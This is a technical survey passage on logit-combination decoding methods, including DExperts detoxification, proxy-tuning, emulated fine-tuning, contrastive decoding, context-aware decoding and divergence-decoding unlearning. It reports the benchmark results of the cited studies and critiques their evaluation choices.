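Steering a model away from toxic text with the DExperts formula does not require fine-tuned experts. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues proposed Goodtriever, which uses the same formula but replaces the two fine-tuned models with two searchable stores of text, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. At each step, Goodtriever finds the passages in each store that most resemble the text so far and turns the tokens that followed them into probabilities. On GPT-2 Large, the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.04 with Goodtriever and 0.02 with DExperts, at a perplexity of about 27 for both.

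Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, compared DExperts with Goodtriever in nine languages, using mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had far less training data than the 2021 study, with 3,500 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic comments in English. In six European languages with original comments, DExperts reduced the average highest toxicity score by 28%, from 0.37 to 0.27, and Goodtriever by 38%. When they added languages with fewer resources and trained on translated comments, the overall reductions were 24% and 36%. In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, DExperts reduced the score by only 13%, compared with 31% for Goodtriever.

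In that last comparison, every language had translations of the same English comments. When the researchers translated different comments into each language, DExperts' reduction in the three weaker languages rose to 43%. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which, unlike a store of examples, lets a model apply what it learns in one language to another. Goodtriever's advantage therefore depended on the training data. The researchers had also fine-tuned the experts more gently than usual to protect text quality, which they say slightly weakened DExperts.

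Results from one base model may not carry over to another. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a different detoxification method, ran DExperts at a strength of 1.8 on two models. Perplexity was 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but 25.92 on OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. DExperts can also add to the effect of training. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing* cites an experiment in which researchers applied DExperts to a model already trained on non-toxic text. The chance of a toxic continuation was 14%, much lower than with the training alone.

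Two studies from 2026 retested DExperts, both on GPT-2. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used the original experts with GPT-2 Small and lowered α to 1.5 to make the text more natural. They generated one continuation per prompt, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires all 25 continuations of a prompt to be harmless.

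Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs, and Perspective classified 1.5% of the steered continuations as toxic. They conclude that an anti-expert trained on openly toxic comments misses subtler hate. That is plausible, but they did not run unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts, so the figure doesn't show how much DExperts helped. The true rate may also be higher, since Perspective often misses this kind of hate.

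The second retest was much less favorable to DExperts. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text. They generated three continuations of each prompt at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most likely token. DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 0.639 to 0.562, while GeDi reduced it to 0.250.

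Perplexity was almost unchanged, at 4.18 against 4.13, which suggests that DExperts changed little of the text. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the failure of another decoding method, SASA, to the low temperature, because a modest adjustment rarely changes the choice when one token has nearly all the probability. The low temperature may also have weakened DExperts if the program applied it before adding the difference between the experts' logits. A temperature of 0.1 makes the gaps between the base model's logits ten times larger, so an α of 2 would then act like an α of 0.2. The poor result may therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as the harder prompts.

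Saglam and Kalogerias also tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, all far newer than GPT-2, but they left DExperts out of those comparisons because it would have needed new experts for each model. Their study therefore does not show how well DExperts would detoxify newer models.

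## Proxy-tuning: carrying a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

In the DExperts experiments, the expert and anti-expert had opposite training. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) kept the formula but used a small fine-tuned model as the expert and the same model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert. They added the difference between the two models' logits to the logits of a large model that had only been pretrained. The aim was to give the large model everything fine-tuning had taught the small one, such as answering a question instead of continuing the text.

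Alisa Liu, the first author of the DExperts paper, also led the 2024 work, which named the method proxy-tuning. The small model is a proxy because it goes through the training in place of the large one. The strength α is fixed at 1, so the next token comes from

softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

Most of the 2024 experiments used Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). The base was the untuned 13B or 70B model, the expert was the 7B chat model and the anti-expert was the untuned 7B model. Meta had also tuned chat versions of the larger models, so Liu and colleagues could compare proxy-tuning with direct tuning.

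### Two ways to group the sum

The three terms can be grouped in two ways:

z + (z⁺ − z⁻) is the large untuned model plus the effect of tuning.

z⁺ + (z − z⁻) is the small tuned model plus the effect of scale.

Liu and colleagues compare the second grouping to contrastive decoding, which also looks at the difference between a large and a small model.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which one. The large untuned model knows the place but may respond with the year. With invented probabilities for three possible answers, the calculation looks like this:

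| | "Paris" | "Beijing" | "1955" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Small untuned model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Small tuned model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Effect of tuning (small tuned ÷ small untuned) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Effect of scale (large untuned ÷ small untuned) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Proxy-tuned model | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the effect of tuning gives the last row, as does multiplying the small tuned model's probabilities by the effect of scale. The correct answer, "Paris", gets a probability of 0.81, although neither the large untuned model nor the small tuned model gave it more than 0.45.

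The first grouping reproduces a directly tuned large model exactly if tuning changes the large model's logits in the same way as the small model's. The second does so if scale changes a tuned model's logits in the same way as an untuned model's, which is the same condition rearranged. Merchant and Levy, who used the sum to remove knowledge of particular years, state a looser version that allows α to vary: some choice of α and small models recovers the target exactly if and only if the difference between the two large models is linear in the logits. Because this condition may not hold, they also tested a cruder rule that only bans the k tokens with the largest unwanted difference between the small models.

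The groupings suggest different tests. If the effect of tuning carries over, the proxy-tuned model should beat the large untuned model. If the effect of scale carries over, it should also beat the small tuned model. The second test matters more in practice, because anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has the small tuned model and could run it alone with much less compute.

### The Llama 2 results

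Liu and colleagues first tested how well proxy-tuning transfers instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. AlpacaFarm measures how often a model's responses to open-ended instructions beat those of a comparison model. GSM consists of arithmetic word problems, and ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with toxic text. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models answer them either by multiple choice or in their own words, and the open answers must be both true and informative. The table gives percentages, with the shares of the gap calculated from the scores.

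| | AlpacaFarm | GSM | ToxiGen (lower is better) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 7B, tuned (the expert) | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| Share of gap closed by proxy-tuning | 97 | 53 | 100 | 65 | 121 |
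| Share of gap closed by the 7B expert alone | 91 | 32 | 100 | 52 | 107 |

The "gap closed" is proxy-tuning's improvement over the untuned model divided by the improvement from direct tuning. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88.1% for the 70B model and 91.1% for the 13B model. The 70B model had a large shortfall in arithmetic, where the proxy-tuned version solved 32.0% of the problems and the directly tuned version solved 51.8%. The average partly hides this shortfall because it also includes a score of 121% on open TruthfulQA answers, where proxy-tuning improved the model more than direct tuning did.

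The average also depends heavily on the starting point. Untuned models do badly on these tests largely because they don't respond to instructions, which even a small chat model does. By the same calculation, the 7B expert alone closes about 76% of the gap. In arithmetic, proxy-tuning scored 9.0 points above the expert, which is 31% of the 28.8-point gap between the 7B and 70B chat models. At 70B, proxy-tuning matched or beat the expert on all five measures, as the second grouping predicts, but by much less than one would expect from the 88.1% figure.

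On open TruthfulQA questions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70B model's answers were true and 92.8% were informative, compared with 85.8% and 93.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that a model can lose when training changes its weights. The multiple-choice results don't fit this explanation well, since the directly tuned model scored 9.1 points higher. The advantage may lie more in how the proxy-tuned model phrases its answers than in what it knows. The directly tuned 70B model was also a weak baseline on the open questions, where it scored lower than the directly tuned 7B model.

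The results on code were worse. The expert was a 7B version of Code Llama, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code and then on Python. The scores estimate the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a programming problem passes all the tests.

| | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code expert alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B, untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
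| 13B, directly tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B, untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B, directly tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning nearly doubled the 13B model's score on CodexEval, but it still scored below the 7B expert alone. The proxy-tuned models beat the expert in only one of four comparisons, with the 70B model on CodexEval. Liu and colleagues explain this with the second grouping, in which the effect of scale comes from two general-purpose models. What a larger general model has learned may be of little use to a small model that already specialises in code. The directly tuned models show that scale does help with code when the larger model also gets the specialised training.

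Experts tuned for a single task worked better. Liu and colleagues trained one 7B expert on trivia questions and another on arithmetic problems, then used each to steer the 70B model. The 70B model's trivia score rose from 45.2 to 62.7, close to the 63.1 from direct tuning. Its arithmetic score reached 53.9, compared with 40.6 for the expert alone and 67.9 for direct tuning. The same 70B model had scored 32.0 in arithmetic with the chat expert, so the choice of expert accounted for much of the earlier shortfall.

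The arithmetic training data placed each final answer after four hash symbols, a format that only the expert was trained on. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' responses used this format. The difference between two small models' logits can therefore make a very unlikely token the most likely one. The nucleus cut in DExperts might have blocked this useful change along with harmful ones.

### Which tokens change

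In one arithmetic problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The untuned 13B model answered "$16" without showing any work, while the proxy-tuned version subtracted the eggs step by step and reached the correct answer of $18.

To find out what steering contributes to such answers, Liu and colleagues took the most likely token under the proxy-tuned 13B model at each step and measured how much more probable it was than under the untuned model. The average increase was 0.131 on the left side of equations, which sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one number is correct. For 16 − 3 = 13, this means that steering has more effect on the choice to subtract 3 from 16 than on the result.

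On TruthfulQA, the words that gained the most probability included "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" (as in "is a common myth") and "provide" (usually in "I cannot provide"). Liu and colleagues take both results as support for the view that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge. The equation result may have a simpler explanation. After reading "16 − 3 =", an untuned model may already give "13" a probability near 1, so its probability could rise very little. In that case, the ability to calculate would still come from the large model and not from the pair.

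Liu and colleagues also varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose with α throughout this range. The share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often. An α of 1 is therefore a convenient default, but the best value depends on how much a user minds uninformative answers.

### A test on GPT-3.5

The Llama 2 weights were all public, so Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, which they could use only through OpenAI's paid service. They wanted to update the model with news from after September 2021, when its training data ended. The service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token and only the letters A to D matter.

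The 3,531 questions came from news quizzes published between June 2022 and December 2023. To make the expert, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ten articles per question, which they found with Google. This raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the trained and untrained 7B models' scores to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or roughly 80 more correct answers.

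The expert was much less accurate than GPT-3.5 but still improved it, as we would expect if the small models' shared errors cancel. The gain was small, even though Liu and colleagues had made the test easier by choosing articles that matched its questions. They call this an "oracle" expert and say that a realistic version would train on web text from after 2021. The test also doesn't show whether proxy-tuning can update longer answers, where the new facts would have to appear in the text.

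### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same formula by treating fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained model. In this view, every fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, which can be written as the log ratio between the tuned and untuned models. Adding a small pair's log ratio to a large model's log-probabilities then imitates training the large model on the small pair's reward. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* derives the sum from a similar objective, using a small model before and after reinforcement learning as the pair. The argument is exact only for whole texts, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that renormalising at every token is an approximation.

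"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" calls the method emulated fine-tuning and uses it to separate the effects of larger-scale pretraining from those of larger-scale fine-tuning. "Up-scaling", which is the same as proxy-tuning, steers a large pretrained model with a small pair of models, one tuned and one untuned. "Down-scaling" steers a small pretrained model with a large pair, for example by adding the difference between the logits of the 70B chat and untuned models to the logits of the untuned 7B model. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, but it shows what large-scale fine-tuning contributes without large-scale pretraining.

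Mitchell and colleagues tested both combinations on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, another family of open models, whose largest has 180 billion parameters. They used 256 everyday chatbot requests and 256 prompts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They had GPT-4 estimate how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with each response and count its factual errors.

Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, and scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. This figure is not comparable with the 88.1% for proxy-tuning, which uses the large untuned model as its baseline. Using the small tuned model as the baseline is stricter because it excludes what the expert could already do.

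The factuality result depends on GPT-4's judgment, which Mitchell and colleagues checked against human raters on 100 answers. GPT-4 and the raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers examined 30 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. That suggests the raters were careless, but the check was small and the researchers judged who was right themselves.

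Changes in individual tokens also fit this division between facts and helpfulness. The up-scaled model's probabilities were close to the small tuned model's for most tokens and very different for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was in part of the calorie count. Liu and colleagues had found that tuning mostly changed reasoning and style. This comparison instead measures the effect of scale, which changed a fact in this example.

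Mitchell and colleagues also tested the formula with two pairs at once. They trained one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, and weighted their log ratios by λ and 1 − λ. These aims conflict when, for example, someone asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars. Changing λ moved the model smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. Steering the 70B model with the same pairs gave more helpful answers at a given rate of harmful ones.

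### Pairs from a different model family

Proxy-tuning originally required all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by making each model predict the next byte instead of the next token. A byte is a unit of stored text, such as one English letter. The method calculates a byte's probability by adding up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte. All models then score the same list of bytes, so their scores can be combined in the usual way.

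They used the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K, the same problems as GSM) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The proxy-tuned model scored more than 20 points higher than either of the other two on arithmetic and academic knowledge. The untuned model's MMLU score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably reflects difficulty with the question format more than missing knowledge. On instructions, the proxy-tuned model only tied with the expert, which agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends more on the scale of fine-tuning than on the scale of pretraining.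 Hayase and colleagues did not include a directly tuned 8B model, so their results don't show how much of its performance proxy-tuning recovers.

### Carrying over reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, because a solution may run to thousands of tokens and a single wrong choice can spoil it. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) steered the 32B version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with pairs of three sizes, in which the expert had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The last column gives the share of the gap closed, averaged across six mathematics tests.

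| | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 68.6 | 52.5 | 3.3 | 0% |
| Steered by a 1.5B pair | 73.7 | 54.7 | 12.5 | about 27% |
| Steered by a 7B pair | 79.0 | 58.4 | 16.4 | 63% |
| Steered by a 14B pair | 80.7 | 65.2 | 18.3 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, directly trained | 81.3 | 69.6 | 27.6 | 100% |

Larger pairs worked better, although the 1.5B pair was also disadvantaged because its expert was trained with a different prompt. With the 7B and 14B pairs, the steered model outscored its expert on all six tests. The gains were weakest on AIME, a difficult competition. The 14B expert scored 14.4 there by itself, so steering the 32B model added only 3.9 of the 13.2 points that direct training would have added.

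Ouyang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's choices. They fed 50 solutions from the directly trained 32B model to the untrained one, token by token. The untrained model's top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time. Many of the exceptions were words that start a check or a new approach. Steering raised the match to 96.4%, removing only about a quarter of the disagreements. A steered model can evidently reach many of the same correct answers without choosing all the same tokens as the trained model.

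They also tested the assumption behind the first grouping, that training changes small and large models' logits in the same way. At each position in a solution, they compared the direction of the change across model sizes. Proxy-tuning closed more of the gap when the directions matched more closely. This correlation comes from a handful of model pairs, but it suggests a way to predict whether a pair will transfer well. On MATH500, the method worked reasonably well at any α between 0.3 and 1.5, and best at 0.5.

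Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a much smaller pair. The expert was a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions in which a stronger model checks and corrects itself. It steered the same Qwen2.5-32B model, which is 21 times larger, without further training. The average score on six tests of mathematics, science and programming rose 21.5%, from 35.0 to 42.5. A 32B model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 such solutions averaged 60.2, so steering closed 30% of the gap between the unsteered model and the trained one.

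Another 32B model, which other researchers had tuned on only 1,000 examples, averaged 51.7. A small amount of direct tuning therefore did better than steering with the 1.5B pair, though it requires being able to tune a 32B model. Zhang and colleagues also steered DeepSeek's 32B model, which already had reasoning training. Using a pair of 1.5B models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, raised its score from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025.

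Their method also worked across model families. They matched each token in one vocabulary to the token with the most similar spelling in the other, which is simpler than working with bytes but less exact. The Qwen pair improved mathematics scores for Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by up to 25.9 percentage points.

### When the small tuned model does better alone

Results are less favorable on short, specialised tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy Tuning for Financial Sentiment Analysis*, report that proxy-tuning improved on the base model by 36.67% and reached over 90% of the tuned model's performance. The second figure is a share of the tuned model's score, not of the gap between the base and tuned models. For example, if the base model scored 60 and the tuned model 90, a 36.67% improvement would give a score of 82, which is 91% of the tuned model's score but closes only 73%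 of the gap.

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 11 datasets of text classification, question answering and logical inference. The table gives average accuracy. "Fully tuned" means training changed all of a model's weights.

| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Small, fully tuned | Large, fully tuned |
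|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.92 | 84.92 | 85.33 | 88.58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (v0.1) | 77.22 | 81.85 | 87.53 | 90.38 |
| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.86 | 84.03 | 90.81 | 92.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (14B) | 79.26 | 87.46 | 90.81 | 94.08 |

"Untuned" here means without training on these tasks, since some of the models already had instruction or reasoning training. In all four cases, the fully tuned small model alone did better than the proxy-tuned large model. Xie and colleagues also tuned the small models with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. The proxy-tuned large models beat the LoRA-tuned small models with Llama 2 and DeepSeek but not with Mistral or Qwen3.

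Llama 2 gained the most from proxy-tuning, but it also scored lowest without it. Qwen3 14B was already good at these tasks, and proxy-tuning slightly lowered its average. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 84.85% to 69.32%, and its accuracy at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event fell from 96.40% to 86.20%.

Xie and colleagues blame the separate training of the small model. It learns to correct its own errors without information about the large model's logits, which will later be combined with its own. A correction that helps the small model can be unnecessary for the large model, or even push it away from a correct answer.

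## Other sources of a positive and negative pair

In DExperts and proxy-tuning, the expert and anti-expert differ in their fine-tuning. The same formula works for any two models that score the same tokens. Subtraction mostly cancels what the two have in common and leaves the effect of their differences. Researchers have built pairs that differ in size, in the text placed before the prompt, or in whether the training data included certain facts. They have also used the difference between proxy-tuning's tuned and untuned models to find out what a fine-tuned model was taught.

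| What differs | Expert | Anti-expert | What mostly cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large model | Small model of the same family | Habits common to both, such as repetition | What only the large model has learned |
| Context | Model with extra text | Same model without it | Knowledge stored in the weights | The effect of the extra text |
| Training data | Small model without certain facts | Small model trained on them | General language skills | Knowledge of those facts, with its sign reversed |
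| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | Original model | What the original already knew | What fine-tuning added |

Most of these methods have no separate base model, because the expert also writes the text. They therefore use the sum for steering with an anti-expert alone:

(1 + α)z⁺ − αz⁻

Some papers write the strength as β and call the multiplier (1 + β).

### A large model minus a small one

Contrastive decoding relies on the observation that large models' failures are even more common in small models. Li and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia passages. Repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for text written by people, so a search for the most probable text would produce repetition. The log ratio between the large and small models was higher for human text (0.62) than for repetitive text (0.21).

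As α grows without limit, the (1 + α) form approaches scoring tokens by the log ratio alone. To exclude nonsense such as "NetMessage", Li and colleagues added a plausibility mask, which keeps a token only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. In the hotel example, "friendly" has a probability of 0.50, so the cutoff is 0.05. The mask keeps "rude" (0.30) and "waiting" (0.20) and removes "mesmerizing" (0.001). After "unic", the cutoff is 0.099 and only "orn" passes. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.02, the cutoff drops to 0.002 and as many as 500 tokens could pass. Equivalently, a token passes if its logit is within about 2.3 of the highest, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

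The mask limits how far behind the leading token another token can start. At α = 1 in the (1 + α) form, a token right at the cutoff overtakes the leader only if its large-to-small probability ratio is more than 10 times the leader's. At α = 0.5, its ratio must be more than 100 times the leader's.

Li and colleagues tested the method by having models write 256-token continuations of news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories, given the first 32 words of each. Human raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling. Removing the mask reduced the text's score for similarity to human writing from 0.92 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

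A bigger gap in size generally gave better text, but only up to a point. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the anti-expert gave a similarity score of 0.73. Such a crude model makes different mistakes from a large one, so subtracting it doesn't remove the large model's failures. The method also did not help with summarisation, where even small models' most likely outputs are good.

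*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) applied the (1 + α) form to reasoning. The expert was Meta's original LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the anti-expert was a similar model with 1.5 billion. Accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0%. These scores beat GPT-3.5's in 2023 but are now mainly of historical interest.

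Subtracting a 7B model instead of the 1.5B one made the arithmetic results worse, perhaps because the 7B model had already learned some of the reasoning that the expert needed. The small anti-expert also lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 72.2% to 69.9%, and on bare calculations from 58.4% to 57.6%. Even a small model gets common facts and simple sums right, so subtracting its scores can penalise correct answers.

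O'Brien and Lewis read 100 solutions to see where the gain in word problems came from. Arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. They conclude that the method improves reasoning but not calculation. These solutions and the separate calculation test both support this, but differences of two or three answers in 100 could easily be chance.

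### One model with and without extra text

A pair can also come from running one model on two versions of the same input. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) put a sentence in front of the prompt and measured how it changed each token's log-probability. They multiplied that change by α and added it to the log-probabilities for the plain prompt. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting with the added sentence. At α = 2 the sentence has twice its usual effect, and at α = −1 the output moves away from what the sentence describes.

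To reduce toxicity, Pei and colleagues wrote a sentence saying that the following text was threatening, profane or full of stereotypes, and set α to −1. This is the anti-expert formula again, with the prompted model as the anti-expert. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, the average Perspective score of OPT-6.7B's continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299. Telling the model instead that the text was not toxic raised the score to 0.441. OPT had no instruction tuning, so mentioning threats and profanity may have made them more likely even in a sentence that denied them. Current chat models might respond much better to that sentence.

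Steering toward positive text also worked. OPT by itself continued 14.1% of negative film reviews in a positive tone. That rose to 36.5% with a sentence announcing positive text, and to 62.4% when Pei and colleagues doubled that sentence's effect. Perplexity rose from 49.6 to 67.1, and steering strengths above about 2.5 tended to produce nonsense. Pei and colleagues had sampled from the whole vocabulary, and they suggest removing unlikely tokens first, as DExperts does.

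Context-aware decoding uses a document in place of the sentence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many the country had won. The model still answered "Two", which had been true when its training data ended. Their remedy is the (1 + α) form, where the expert reads the document and question and the anti-expert reads only the question. With invented probabilities, the calculation at α = 1 looks like this:

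| | "Two" | "Three" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Without the document | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 4 | 1 |
| Combined, renormalised | 0.155 | 0.795 | 0.050 |

"Three" wins because the document made it four times as likely, even though "Two" was still the more likely answer with the document present. (Image generators use the same sum, under the name classifier-free guidance, to follow a written description more closely.)

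Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which researchers had replaced the true answer with a random name. An answer counts as correct if it matches the altered document. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original questions and documents. The NQ-Swap result shows that the model relied more on the document, which is desirable only if the document is right, because a false or malicious document would gain the same influence.

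The method can also hurt when a model already uses the document well. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models had trained on the original questions, and its score on them dropped from 85.5% to 82.5% with the method. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which proposes another contrast for keeping models faithful to their context, cites a "no-worse" version by Tao and Agrawal that aims to avoid such losses.

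*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used context to make both an expert and an anti-expert. The expert received an instruction to be careful and respectful, the anti-expert received a description of a hostile assistant, and the base received the normal prompt. All three were copies of the same unchanged Llama 3.1 8B, so the full DExperts formula needed no training.

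Trache aimed to match individual users' tolerance for harsh language, using prompts from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. Trache inferred which kind of toxicity each person disliked most and chose the pair of instructions accordingly, then measured the average gap between the Perspective scores of the model's answer and those of an answer the person had accepted.

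| | Expert and anti-expert | Anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap at α = 0.25 | +8.65% | +15.28% |
| Change in the gap at α = 2.2 | −12.65% | −9.58% |
| MMLU accuracy at α = 2.2 (70.60% unsteered) | 70.22% | 68.48% |

Adding an expert helped on both measures at high strength, as it had in the original DExperts tests. Weak steering gave worse results than no steering. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the base model's preferences, but that would better explain a lack of improvement than a decline. Results also varied considerably between random samples of prompts, so some of the decline may be noise. The gap in Perspective scores is a poor measure of quality, since a bland and unhelpful answer can have the right toxicity scores. Among users under 45, the average gap did not shrink even at the highest strength.

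### Models trained with and without certain facts

Financial researchers often test an investment strategy on past data. A language model makes this difficult because its training data may include what happened next. Retraining a large model on text from before a given date would solve the problem but costs too much. Merchant and Levy instead steered Google's Gemma 3 27B with two 4B versions, one fine-tuned on the information to remove and the other on information to keep. They named the method divergence decoding.

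Their main test used company takeovers. From 294 large US deals completed between 2010 and 2024, they selected 41 that the 27B model could usually recall and the 4B model usually could not, including Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. They split these deals into two sets and used the method to suppress knowledge of one set while preserving knowledge of the other, then swapped the sets. Each prompt set the date at the end of the year before a deal and asked the steered model to suggest companies that the buyer might acquire.

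Merchant and Levy report that the model named the real target significantly less often with both the logit sum and the cruder rule that bans the k most divergent tokens. The logit sum barely reduced general knowledge, as MMLU accuracy fell from 77.94% to 77.58% at α = 2. Banning 250 tokens lowered it to 75.09%.

The test is easier than a real study of past markets would be. Merchant and Levy chose deals that the 4B model did not know so that fine-tuning would change its logits more. They also trained the anti-expert on the same deals it had to suppress. A researcher who wants a model with no knowledge of events after 2015 would have to remove knowledge of many events that nobody has listed, along with their indirect effects on prices and opinions.

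In a second experiment, Merchant and Levy asked the model for two airline shares to buy. The unsteered model's choices seemed to reflect the airlines' older reputations, although the fortunes of Southwest and United had since reversed. They trained the anti-expert on the two airlines' results for 2014 to 2016 and the expert on those for 2022 to 2024, and the recommendations shifted as intended. This expert and anti-expert pair used the same arithmetic to remove outdated information rather than knowledge of the future.

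Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, ran a more exact test with TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Because the facts are invented, researchers can train one 8B model on all of them and another on only 90%, knowing that the second never saw the rest. The task is to make the first model behave like the second. Merchant and Levy did this with a pair of 1B models that had the same difference in training. The overall score combines forgetting, usefulness and privacy, and the privacy score falls if a model forgets too little or too much.

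| | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all the facts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Model that never saw the 10% | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Logit sum, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ban on the 20 most divergent tokens | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO, one of the two best earlier methods | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The logit sum came very close to matching the model that had never seen the facts. The ban scored higher overall, but it made the forgotten answers less likely than they were for that model. Merchant and Levy illustrate the danger with a recession. If a well-informed observer at the time would have put its chance at 20%, a model that has forgotten too much will give a lower figure, which distorts the test in the opposite direction.

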